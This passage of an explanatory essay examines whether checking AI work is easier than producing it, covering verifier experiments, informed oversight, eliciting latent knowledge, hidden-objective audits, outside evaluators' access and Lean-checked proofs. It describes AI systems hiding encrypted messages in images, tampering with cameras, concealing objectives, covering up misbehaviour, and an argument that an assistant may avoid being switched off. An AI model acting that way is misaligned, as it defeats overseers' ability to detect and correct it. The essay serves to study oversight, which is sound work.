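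These estimates apply only to checking an answer on its own. GPQA does not measure how well the non-experts would have done with a worked explanation to follow or a debate between two chemists to watch. It also excludes waiting for a laboratory result, which might make a chemist's wrong prediction obvious to anybody.

AI systems have since passed the human scores. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that the best models now score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Benchmarking sites such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Scores on Diamond are not directly comparable with the figures of 65 and 34 per cent because, according to Vals AI, it includes only questions that the expert validators answered correctly and at least two of three non-experts got wrong.

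When a model is nearly always right, a non-expert's check would do more harm than good in most uses. Suppose a model is right 95 per cent of the time and a person screens its answers, judging 59 per cent of them correctly. By the formula for a make-and-check loop, the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 5 to 3.5 per cent, but the person rejects 41 per cent of the right answers. On Diamond the person would probably judge fewer than 59 per cent correctly, since that subset leaves out the questions that non-experts found easiest.

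### Does a model need to be stronger than the one it checks?

Experiments on language models can vary the skill of maker and checker separately. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether one model can detect another's errors just by reading its answers. One model answers a question. A second model then reads the question and the answer once and assigns a probability to each token, or word fragment, of the answer. If the answer has T tokens and the second model gives them probabilities p₁ to p_T, the score is

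exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T).

The score rises as the second model assigns lower probabilities to the answer's tokens. The score is 2 if every token gets a probability of 1/2, and 100 if every token gets 1/100. A high score marks an answer as likely to be wrong. Gorbett and Jana measured how well the scores separated wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 again means no better than guessing.

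On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the difference in accuracy between the maker and the checker did not predict how well the checker detected errors (correlation 0.12, p = 0.71). Pairs that differed by 6 percentage points did as well as pairs that differed by 47. Gorbett and Jana suggest that diversity matters instead, because models from different families make different confident mistakes. They conclude that a checker need not be more capable than the maker on tasks like this.

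Sorting their MMLU results by checker shows something else:

| Checker | Checker's own accuracy | Models it checked | Error detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-7B | 72% | 6 | 0.69–0.90 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62% | 5 | 0.71–0.82 |
| OLMo-7B | 56% | 1 | 0.58 |
| Llama-1B | 43% | 2 | 0.56–0.58 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 42% | 1 | 0.57 |

The three least accurate checkers were all close to guessing. The pattern also appears when the maker stays the same. Qwen-7B scored 0.83 at detecting the errors of Gemma-270M, the weakest model in the study. Llama-1B and Qwen-0.5B scored 0.56 and 0.57, although both were far more accurate than Gemma-270M. Whether a checker is good enough for the questions may therefore matter more than its lead over the maker. This conclusion is tentative because only four pairs had a weak checker.

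On TriviaQA, where models write short answers to trivia questions, a larger lead did help (correlation 0.63, p = 0.03). Pairs with a large difference in accuracy averaged 0.78, and pairs with a small one averaged 0.59. Gorbett and Jana explain this by saying that the checker needs knowledge the maker lacks, and a model of similar size may have the same gaps. (Trivia is public, so in this report's terms the checker needs more skill.) When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, which was almost exactly as accurate, it scored 0.42, worse than guessing. Goldman's problem with followers applies here too, because agreement between two models is weak evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

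On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, there was no significant trend. Checking by reading the answer averaged only 0.62, while having the checker solve the problem itself and compare answers averaged 0.90. The second method depends on the checker's ability to do the work. On Gemma-270M's answers, it scored 0.96 with Qwen-7B, which solves 90 per cent of the problems, and 0.74 with Qwen-0.5B, which solves 24 per cent.

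As Gorbett and Jana acknowledge, none of these experiments had a checker less accurate than the maker. That case matters most for scalable oversight. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Does a model judge well only what it can answer?

If checking took as much skill as making, a model would judge answers well only on questions it could answer itself. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 models. Each model answered a set of questions and judged whether other models' answers to them were correct.

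On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89 as a judge on questions that it had answered correctly and 33 on the rest. F1 combines how many of the correct answers the judge accepted with how many of the accepted answers were correct. A gap this large can appear without any difference in the ability to judge, because F1 also depends heavily on how many of the answers were correct to begin with. A judge that approved everything would score 89 if 80 per cent of the answers were right and 33 if only 20 per cent were. Fewer answers are likely to be right on the questions the judge got wrong, because the other models tend to get them wrong too.

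Lin and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly, after adjusting for whether the judged answer was right. Across 33 combinations of judge and dataset, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 and never above 0.5. In these tests, whether a model could answer a question only weakly predicted whether it would judge someone else's answer correctly.

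The weak correlation is less encouraging for oversight than it may sound, because much of it came from judges doing badly on questions they could answer, rather than well on questions they could not. Even Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 rejected only around 60 per cent of wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions that they had themselves answered correctly. All 11 judges leaned towards approval. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers they called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct, so they often accepted wrong answers. Judges that could answer a question did not always use that skill when checking. Giving them their own earlier answers as a reference raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average, though on MMLU-Pro this improved the verdicts only of judges that could answer more than half the questions.

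A more direct test is to ask a model to judge work that it has tried and failed to do. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers had a large model try to repair flawed responses, with and without feedback from a user. The same model then compared pairs of repairs by a smaller model, one made with the feedback and one without. It preferred the repair made with feedback 87.7 per cent of the time when it had repaired the response itself without feedback, and 72.2 per cent of the time when it had needed the feedback.

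The model could often recognise the better repair even on tasks where its own unaided attempt had failed. It did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, though it was less accurate than on other tasks. Choosing the better of two responses is easier than deciding whether a single response is acceptable, because the better one may still be bad. Part of the drop in accuracy may not be due to skill, because a user's feedback can include information about what the user wanted that expertise would not reveal.

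## What if the maker knows something the checker does not?

Makers often know many facts that a checker could not learn through expertise alone, such as what a particular user wanted. These facts may be about the world, how the maker did the work, or the maker's reasons. What the checker can do about a missing fact depends on which kind it is.

### The world, the process and the reasons

The seller of a house knows that the cellar flooded last winter. The buyer's surveyor knows far more about damp but did not see the flood. The flood is a fact about the world, and the surveyor can often learn of it without the seller's help, for instance by asking the neighbours.

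Facts about how the maker did the work are usually harder to get. Suppose a scientist reports an effect that passes the usual 5 per cent test of significance. She may have tested one hypothesis or forty. If she tested forty independent hypotheses and none is true, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent. The paper can read the same in both cases, so a referee who sees only the paper cannot tell how many she tested. Her laboratory notebook would show the number, as long as she could not rewrite it afterwards. Logs of what AI agents do are likewise reliable only if the agents cannot alter them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said that developers should protect the tools that record the systems' activity as critical security infrastructure.

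Reasons can stay hidden even from someone who watched the work. Two financial advisers may read the same documents and recommend the same fund, one because it suits the client and the other because it pays a commission. The fund is equally good either way, but the client has much less reason to trust the second adviser's next recommendation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly describes a misaligned AI system as one that produces its outputs for reasons that people would not endorse.

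### When the checker has the missing fact

The checker can also know something the maker does not. A website stores a scrambled copy of each password and can test a proposed one almost instantly, while someone guessing may need billions of attempts. An answer key gives an exam marker the same kind of advantage, which is lost if a student gets the key.

A checker who knows only a few of the answers can use them to test the maker's work. Suppose a company pays a contractor to label 10,000 photographs and already knows the right labels for 100 of them. If the contractor mislabels 5 per cent at random, the chance that all 100 known photographs come back correct is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The test works only if the contractor cannot tell which photographs have known labels. It is unlikely to catch rare errors, since a single wrong label among the 10,000 would go undetected 99 times in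 100.

### The informed oversight problem

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) ask how to train a system so that its overseer can accurately assess what it does, a problem they call *informed oversight*. Their example is a system that writes novels and may be much less intelligent than its human reader. It could copy an existing novel and reword it just enough that a text search finds nothing, although anyone who compared the two books would see the copying. They credit the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with the general point that a checker can be cleverer than the maker and still miss bad actions, because some are easier to carry out than to detect.

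The system has one fact that the reader lacks, which is the title of the book it copied. A reader who had the title could compare the two books in a day or two, but without it may have to compare the new novel with every other novel in the library.

In another of their examples, system A draws pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure that A is not using them to send hidden messages to system C. A digital picture stores the brightness of each dot as a number, and nobody can see a change in the last binary digit. Anyone can encrypt a message with C's public key, but only C's private key can decrypt it. A can therefore hide an encrypted message in those last digits, where it looks just like the random digits of an ordinary picture. B may be more intelligent than A and also has the public key, but it has no effective way to tell which pictures contain messages. In principle B could compute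 the private key from the public one, but for a well-chosen key that would take longer than anyone can wait.

B could still stop the messages without detecting them, by replacing the last digits of every picture with random ones. This works because B knows where a message would be, but an overseer worried about every kind of misbehaviour does not know what to overwrite.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* contrasts hidden messages with Sudoku. A maker who solves a Sudoku can justify the answer, so the checker can easily reward it. A maker could also prove that a picture contains a hidden message by handing over the message and the steps that encrypted it, but it has no similarly short proof that a picture contains no message.

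Taylor and colleagues distinguish informed oversight from the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where feedback is expensive. In informed oversight, feedback may be cheap, but the system is complex and may be deceptive, so more of the same feedback may not help.

Christiano suggested training the system to submit a report with each piece of work. A report on a novel could list the books that the novel refers to or copies from. Taylor and colleagues doubt that anyone can say in advance what such a report should contain. A list of sources would reveal plagiarism but not a hidden message or some other offence that nobody had thought of.

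The system also needs a reason to report honestly. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders considers rewarding it for the overseer's rating of the work plus the informativeness of its explanation, and points out that this fails when a good explanation lowers the rating. Suppose a copied novel is rated 10 if the overseer thinks it is original and 2 if the report reveals the source, the system's best original novel is rated 4, and an informative report adds 5. The system then gets 10 for copying and hiding the source, but only 7 for copying and revealing it, and 9 for writing an original novel and reporting informatively.

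| What the system does | Rating | Report | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies and says nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Writes an original novel and reports honestly | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Copies and admits it | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Raising the reward for the report from 5 to 7 would make honest original writing the best choice, with a total of 11. But the overseer can withhold those points from a silent copyist only by noticing that the report leaves something out, which requires knowing the fact the overseer was missing.

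According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, oversight would fully succeed, and rule out misalignment, if overseers knew everything the AI system "knew" when it produced an output and always correctly endorsed the output. If a plan might have harmful side effects, overseers could ask the system about them. It would either answer honestly or decide to hide them, and a decision to hide them would show up in its internal processing. The condition does not cover harm the system did not foresee, because the system would have nothing to disclose.

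Private information can cause trouble even when the maker and the checker want the same outcome. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues model a human who can switch off an AI assistant that knows things the human does not. They find that an assistant with exactly the human's goals should sometimes avoid being switched off, because it can know that an action is good when the human cannot see why.

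### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, published a report on how to find out what a model knows. GreaterWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* summarises the report's set-up, in which people train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then search for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may in some sense know about the tampering, but the camera footage doesn't show it.

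ARC's main example is a vault that guards a diamond. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The footage looks the same as if the diamond were still there, so any rule that uses only the footage must give the same verdict in both cases. If a share *q* of such footage comes from tampered cameras, no such rule can be right more often than the larger of *q* and 1 − *q*, however skilled the checker is and however long they watch.

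The natural remedy is to train a "reporter" that looks at the model's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is in the vault. People train it by supplying the right answers in cases they understand. ARC worries that two very different reporters would do perfectly on those cases: one that translates the model's internal information about the diamond into an answer, and one that predicts what a person watching the footage would say. They disagree only when the footage fools the person, and people can't supply correct training answers for those cases because they are fooled too.

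One proposal is to give the people better sensors and AI assistants, so they are harder to fool. This shrinks the problem, but the two reporters still agree on everything the better-equipped people can see. Another is to penalise complicated or slow reporters, in the hope that simulating a person takes more work than reading off a fact the model already has. ARC answers that the model's concepts may be so unlike human ones that translating them is harder than simulating a person.

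Burns and colleagues (2022) searched inside language models, without using human answers, for a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) showed that many features other than truth pass this test, so the test alone cannot identify what a model knows.

These objections do not show that ordinary training would produce the wrong reporter. ARC wanted a method that works even in the worst case, and a developer might reasonably accept one that usually works. But a developer who got the wrong reporter would have trouble noticing, because it gives the answers people expect.

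ARC has since worked on mechanistic anomaly detection, a tool for telling whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". It would raise an alarm if the vault looked safe because of a photograph rather than because the diamond was there, even if nobody could say what was wrong. ARC's plan lists the tool as an optional ingredient and describes what would follow if the ingredients work as hoped, so the work is still a research programme.

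### Paying to learn a hidden fact

Economists studied similar problems long before AI researchers did. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni described *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. For example, a garage might tell a driver that her gearbox needs replacing. The car runs well after the repair, but it would also have done so if the old gearbox had been fine. Another mechanic could not tell her whether she needed the repair without seeing the old gearbox. She can protect herself by having one garage diagnose the fault and another repair it. This removes the first garage's motive to lie, though it does not show her whether the diagnosis was right.

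Sometimes the checker can pay to find out what the maker knows. In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of *costly state verification*, an investor can see how much a project earned only by paying for an audit. Suppose the project earns either 100 or 30, and the contract requires the owner to pay 60 or submit to an audit and hand over everything. An owner who earned 100 but claimed to have earned 30 would lose all 100, so it is better to pay the 60. The investor then needs to audit only in bad years. If three years in ten are bad and an audit costs 5, the average cost is 1.5 a year, compared with 5 for auditing every year. Townsend showed that this kind of contract, which resembles ordinary debt, is optimal under his assumptions when audits are not decided at random.

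An audit turns a shortage of knowledge into a cost, but only if evidence of the hidden fact still exists and someone the checker trusts can reach and interpret it. Somebody can open ARC's vault and look. A reader who suspects plagiarism can pay for a computer to compare the novel with every published book, but not with a manuscript that exists only on the maker's hard drive. If nobody recorded what an AI system did during a run and its actions left no other trace, no amount of money will recover that information. The maker's reasons are the hardest case, since paying for an audit helps only if somebody knows how to read those reasons from the system's internals.

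### How much data does it take to check a learned model?

Training data come in countable units, which makes it easy to state how much information a task requires. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) ask whether a client who buys a model from a company with far more data can check it with fewer labelled examples than it would take to learn one. A good model is one whose error rate is at most a small amount ε above the lowest rate achievable in an agreed class of models. With high probability, the client must accept good models from an honest seller and reject bad ones from a dishonest seller, even one with unlimited computing power.

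If the client knows that some model in the class is almost perfect, they can check the seller's model simply by counting its errors on a random sample. By a standard bound, 738 examples are enough to estimate the error rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, however complicated the model is. The number needed for learning grows in proportion to *d*, a measure of the class's complexity known as the VC dimension. Because *d* can be arbitrarily large, there is no limit to how many fewer examples checking can need than learning.

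The client usually does not know how good the best model is. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, describes a buyer who tests a seller's model and finds it 80 per cent accurate. That could be excellent for a hard task or poor for an easy one. The buyer can measure the model's errors, but also needs evidence that no other model in the class would make far fewer.

The seller can sometimes provide that evidence. Suppose the task is to predict who will pass an exam, and every model in the class is a single cut-off that predicts a pass for everyone who studied longer than a certain number of hours. The seller's cut-off is wrong about 15 per cent of students. To show that no cut-off does better, the seller points to two groups:

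1. 15 per cent of students studied for less than 5 hours and passed.
2. Another 15 per cent studied for more than 10 hours and failed.

If a cut-off is right about any student in group 1, it must be below 5 hours. It then predicts a pass for everyone in group 2 and is wrong about all of them. So every cut-off is wrong about all of one group or the other, which is at least 15 per cent of students. The buyer only has to confirm the two percentages, which takes a fixed number of examples for a given accuracy.

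Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models made of *d* cut-offs. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, learning such a model takes a number of examples proportional to *d*, while checking takes roughly √*d*. For *d* = 10,000, checking takes on the order of 100 examples and learning on the order of 10,000. The check guarantees only that the accepted model's error is at most twice the best possible, plus ε. But they prove that learning to this looser standard also takes about *d* examples, so the looser standard does not explain the saving.

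For another class of models, checking takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. Each model in the class answers 0 on exactly half of the possible inputs and 1 on the rest. In the hard case the right answer is always 1, so the best model answers 0 on inputs that rarely occur. To tell whether the seller's model is close to the best, the buyer has to find out which inputs are rare, and this requires the large number of examples. The result holds whatever access the seller has to the data, even if the seller knows everything about the inputs.

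The buyer can also have the wrong kind of data. Some classes seem hard to learn from random examples and manageable only for someone who can choose inputs and ask for their labels. Goldwasser and colleagues show how a buyer with only random examples can check models for these classes. The buyer asks the seller for labels but arranges the questions so that it already knows the answers to a random subset, much as the company did with its photographs.

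None of these checks requires the buyer to know how the seller trained the model. A cryptographic proof that the seller ran the agreed training procedure would not show that the model performs well, because the data might have been poor, and a model can perform badly even after flawless training on good data. *Refereed Learning* (2025) observes that related work mostly verifies that a specific algorithm ran correctly, rather than evaluating an opaque model of unknown origin.

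### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

A checker learns little from a low error rate about why a model gives its answers. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether auditors could find out. They trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's outputs during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it did not belong. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal this. The model also exploited other flaws that the documents described but that it had not been trained to exploit.

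Four teams had three days to investigate without knowing the objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

The result is consistent with the restricted team lacking knowledge rather than time or skill, but four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the restricted one. The restricted team had neither the weights nor the data, so the comparison does not show which mattered more. The data may have been unusually helpful, because they included documents describing the flaws that the model exploited.

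In 2026 outsiders ran related tests inside AI companies. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In another test, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring systems. Both tests revealed new vulnerabilities. They tested the monitoring rather than any model's objectives, so they do not repeat the experiment with the four teams.

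### What outside evaluators are allowed to see

AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators information that the public lacks. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave it non-public internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. The documents have an advantage over the other evidence because staff wrote them before anyone knew what METR would ask. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to their unedited written reasoning.

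In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the arrangement that followed in October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stayed off limits. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

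| Level | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | A narrowly defined question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly what an employee can | Similar to level 2 |

Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This matters because an evaluator may not know which document to ask for.

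Employee-level access lets checkers learn much of what the maker knows, but it leaves them short of time. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* argues that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that some will go unread. He notes that large banks, to which Anthropic compares its arrangement, have whole teams of resident examiners. He works for a security firm and gives no figures, but his point is hard to dispute because the company produces far more material than six people can read.

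OpenAI has also promised embedded evaluators, but in October it was still finalising contracts with them, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Whichever account is right, evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

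Two reviews that METR published in November 2026 show what access can add. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about eleven weeks of work by METR staff with internal data and interviews. It concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders would have had trouble reaching that conclusion because, as thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the released models alone were also consistent with a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. The scores of unreleased models made that reading untenable. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible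 that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's readers are in a weaker position, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the details could show competitors how to go faster. METR could list the kinds of evidence it was unable to discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they have to rely largely on METR's record and independence to judge its conclusion, much as Goldman's novice does when judging an expert.

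METR could not settle the matter either, even after seeing the evidence. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were still unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

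## Can checking be easier in one sense and not in another?

Checking a task can take less of one resource than doing it, but no less of the others. Similarly, a person who checks work can be short of one resource and have enough of the others. METR's staff inside Anthropic have the access and expertise to check the company's work but too little time, while readers of their reports have as much time as they like but can't see the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

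In the table, a gap in one resource means that as that resource alone decreases, making becomes impossible before checking does. A reversed gap means that checking becomes impossible first.

| Work, and how to check it | Cost | Skill | Knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A key filed by hand for an old lock: turn it in the lock | gap | gap | gap |
| A solved Sudoku: look for repeated digits | gap | gap | none |
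| The whereabouts of a lost earring: look there | gap | none | gap |
| A misfiled folder from a large archive: read its label | gap | none | none |
| Tomorrow's weather forecast: wait and look outside | reversed | gap | gap |
| A sonata recorded in one take: listen with the score | none | gap | none |
| A resident's restaurant tip: eat there | reversed | none | gap |
| The sum of two 900-digit numbers: add them again | none | none | none |

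A locksmith needs the pattern of the lock's pins, practice with a file and perhaps an hour to make a key. The owner can check it in a few seconds by turning it in the lock, without the pattern or the practice.

Solving a sudoku and checking a finished grid both require the printed clues. Solving takes more skill than checking only when there is a deadline, because solving a hard puzzle in twenty minutes takes technique.

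To find her lost earring, the owner has to know which way she walked yesterday and spend an afternoon retracing her steps. A friend who hears that it is under a certain bench can check in a minute without knowing the route. Neither of them needs any skill beyond eyesight.

Finding a folder among 5,000 others can take a day, and confirming that it is the right one takes a glance. Both jobs require the folder's name and the ability to read, so checking is easier in cost alone. When a specialist proof takes years to find and days to referee, the gap is usually not in cost alone, because refereeing also takes somewhat less skill.

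A meteorologist with readings from weather stations can forecast tomorrow's weather in an hour. Anyone can check the forecast without the readings or the training, but they have to wait a day, which takes time but hardly any labour.

A pianist who knows a sonata can record it in half an hour. Listening for wrong notes takes just as long and requires the same score, but it takes less skill, since many people who can follow a score could not play the sonata.

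Checking a restaurant tip can take less knowledge than giving it but more time. A resident can name a good place in seconds because she has eaten there. A visitor with an equally good palate can test her tip without having been there before, but it takes him a whole evening. If he had to find a good restaurant alone, he would sit through several bad dinners first, so checking a tip would take him less time than searching.

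*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a sum as an example of a task that takes about as much work to check as to do. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, adds translation and retrieving one number from a table somewhere in a PDF. Translation seems a doubtful case, since a bilingual reader can usually compare a translation with the original faster than she could write it. In the PDF example, checking is easier if the model gives the page, because the checker no longer has to search for the table.

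The years spent testing a drug are part of the time it takes to make one that works, because a chemist who had to be right 95 times in 100 would probably need trials too. A drug trial therefore doesn't belong with the sonata, even though nurses who follow a fixed protocol can test a drug that none of them could design. Comparing the length of the trial with the time it takes to propose a drug treats an untested guess as finished work. The essay on verifier's law makes a similar comparison with a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but which takes years to test.

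Checking can be easier than doing in any combination of the three senses, including none, and each of the eight combinations has an everyday example or a simple arithmetical one. Work that is easier to check in one sense, or even two, is therefore not necessarily easier to check in the others. An argument that relies on checking taking both less time and less expertise needs separate evidence for each.

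Suppose a beginner can check a Sudoku solution in a minute but cannot solve the puzzle in that time. Either more time or better technique would let him solve it, so the observation alone does not show which he lacks. To find out, an experimenter has to change one resource at a time.

### A theorem that a computer has checked

A single piece of work can also need several checks, each with different gaps between doing and checking. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model's answer is that solutions can break down in finite time. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that the system found a proof after 88 hours, and that a second model took 17 more hours to formalise it, or write it in a language that a computer can check. It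 also quotes an estimate that the Navier–Stokes run would cost an ordinary customer about 22 million dollars.

The proof is written in Lean, so anyone can download the files and have a computer check every step, which takes some computer time but no mathematics. The person checking also needs to confirm that the proof doesn't use extra axioms or "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. As with a Sudoku, running the check takes far less time and skill than finding the proof, but no less information about the problem.

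Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author claims. For example, Lean will accept a proof that some natural number equals itself minus one, because its subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. A reader who knows this convention would spot the problem at once, but an outsider would see only that the file runs. To check a formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, a reader must know, among other things, which solutions count as well-behaved and what forces may act on the fluid.

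Checking the statement can still save a specialist a lot of time. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in 249 pages, each with a Lean proof (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*). A specialist who trusts Lean can read the formal statements and the definitions behind them, and let the computer check the rest of the proof. This shortcut is not available for proofs without a Lean version. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research-level problems, OpenAI acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

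### Does the written proof match the formal one?

Mathematicians learn from the written proof, but Lean may have checked a different one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) describe a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave the model GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The faulty proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the polynomial equals 1. Astra's Lean proof used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

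Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean files. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. The paper and the Lean files also bound a pressure term with different inequalities and different arguments. None of this casts doubt on the main theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked one of them, and people still have to check the other.

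Bastounis and colleagues call the experts' manual comparison "delicate and highly time consuming". Astra described each mismatch in a little over three minutes, but they had told it which lemma or bound to examine, so the times do not show how long Astra would take to find a mismatch without a hint.

They also argue that faithful translation into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Wentworth's example of the halting program, this claim covers every possible case, so it does not show that any particular paper is hard to compare with its Lean version.

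### Is the result new?

A correct theorem may not be new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems, which are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, objected that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found published work that Bloom had missed. Checking the proofs step by step, with or without Lean, would not have shown that the problems had already been solved.

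Confirming that a result is old takes little time once somebody names the earlier paper, but to confirm that it is new, someone has to rule out every earlier paper, including those in other fields that use different words for the same thing. Familiarity with published papers counts as skill here, but Bloom's case is close to a lack of knowledge. He knew the problems well enough to maintain the list but did not know that certain papers existed. GPT-5 was useful because it could quickly search a scattered literature for them.

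Checking whether a model used somebody's *unpublished* work depends on knowledge in the strict sense. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). An expert who reads the proof may notice a resemblance, but settling the dispute would take reliable records of what the company and its model had access to.

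### How much of OpenAI's October release have others checked?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

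That left 719 manuscripts. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 of them, or about 42 per cent, had a formalised main result, and Infobae still gave that percentage in late November. Anyone can rerun the Lean files for those 300, but experts still have to judge whether the formal statements match the claims and whether the results are new. For the other 419, readers have only the written argument.

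Independent confirmation takes much longer than publication. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that when the manuscripts came out, mathematicians had not confirmed the major claims and the advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the manuscripts without a Lean proof. The three withdrawals are a poor guide to the error rate, because nobody could have read more than a small part of the collection in a day.

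The manuscripts are also hard to read. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI rubbish, and that a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the manuscript about a favourite problem. Hector Pasten, at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, was more positive about the citations in the papers he looked at. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, but that hardly helps when even a specialist cannot follow the proof.

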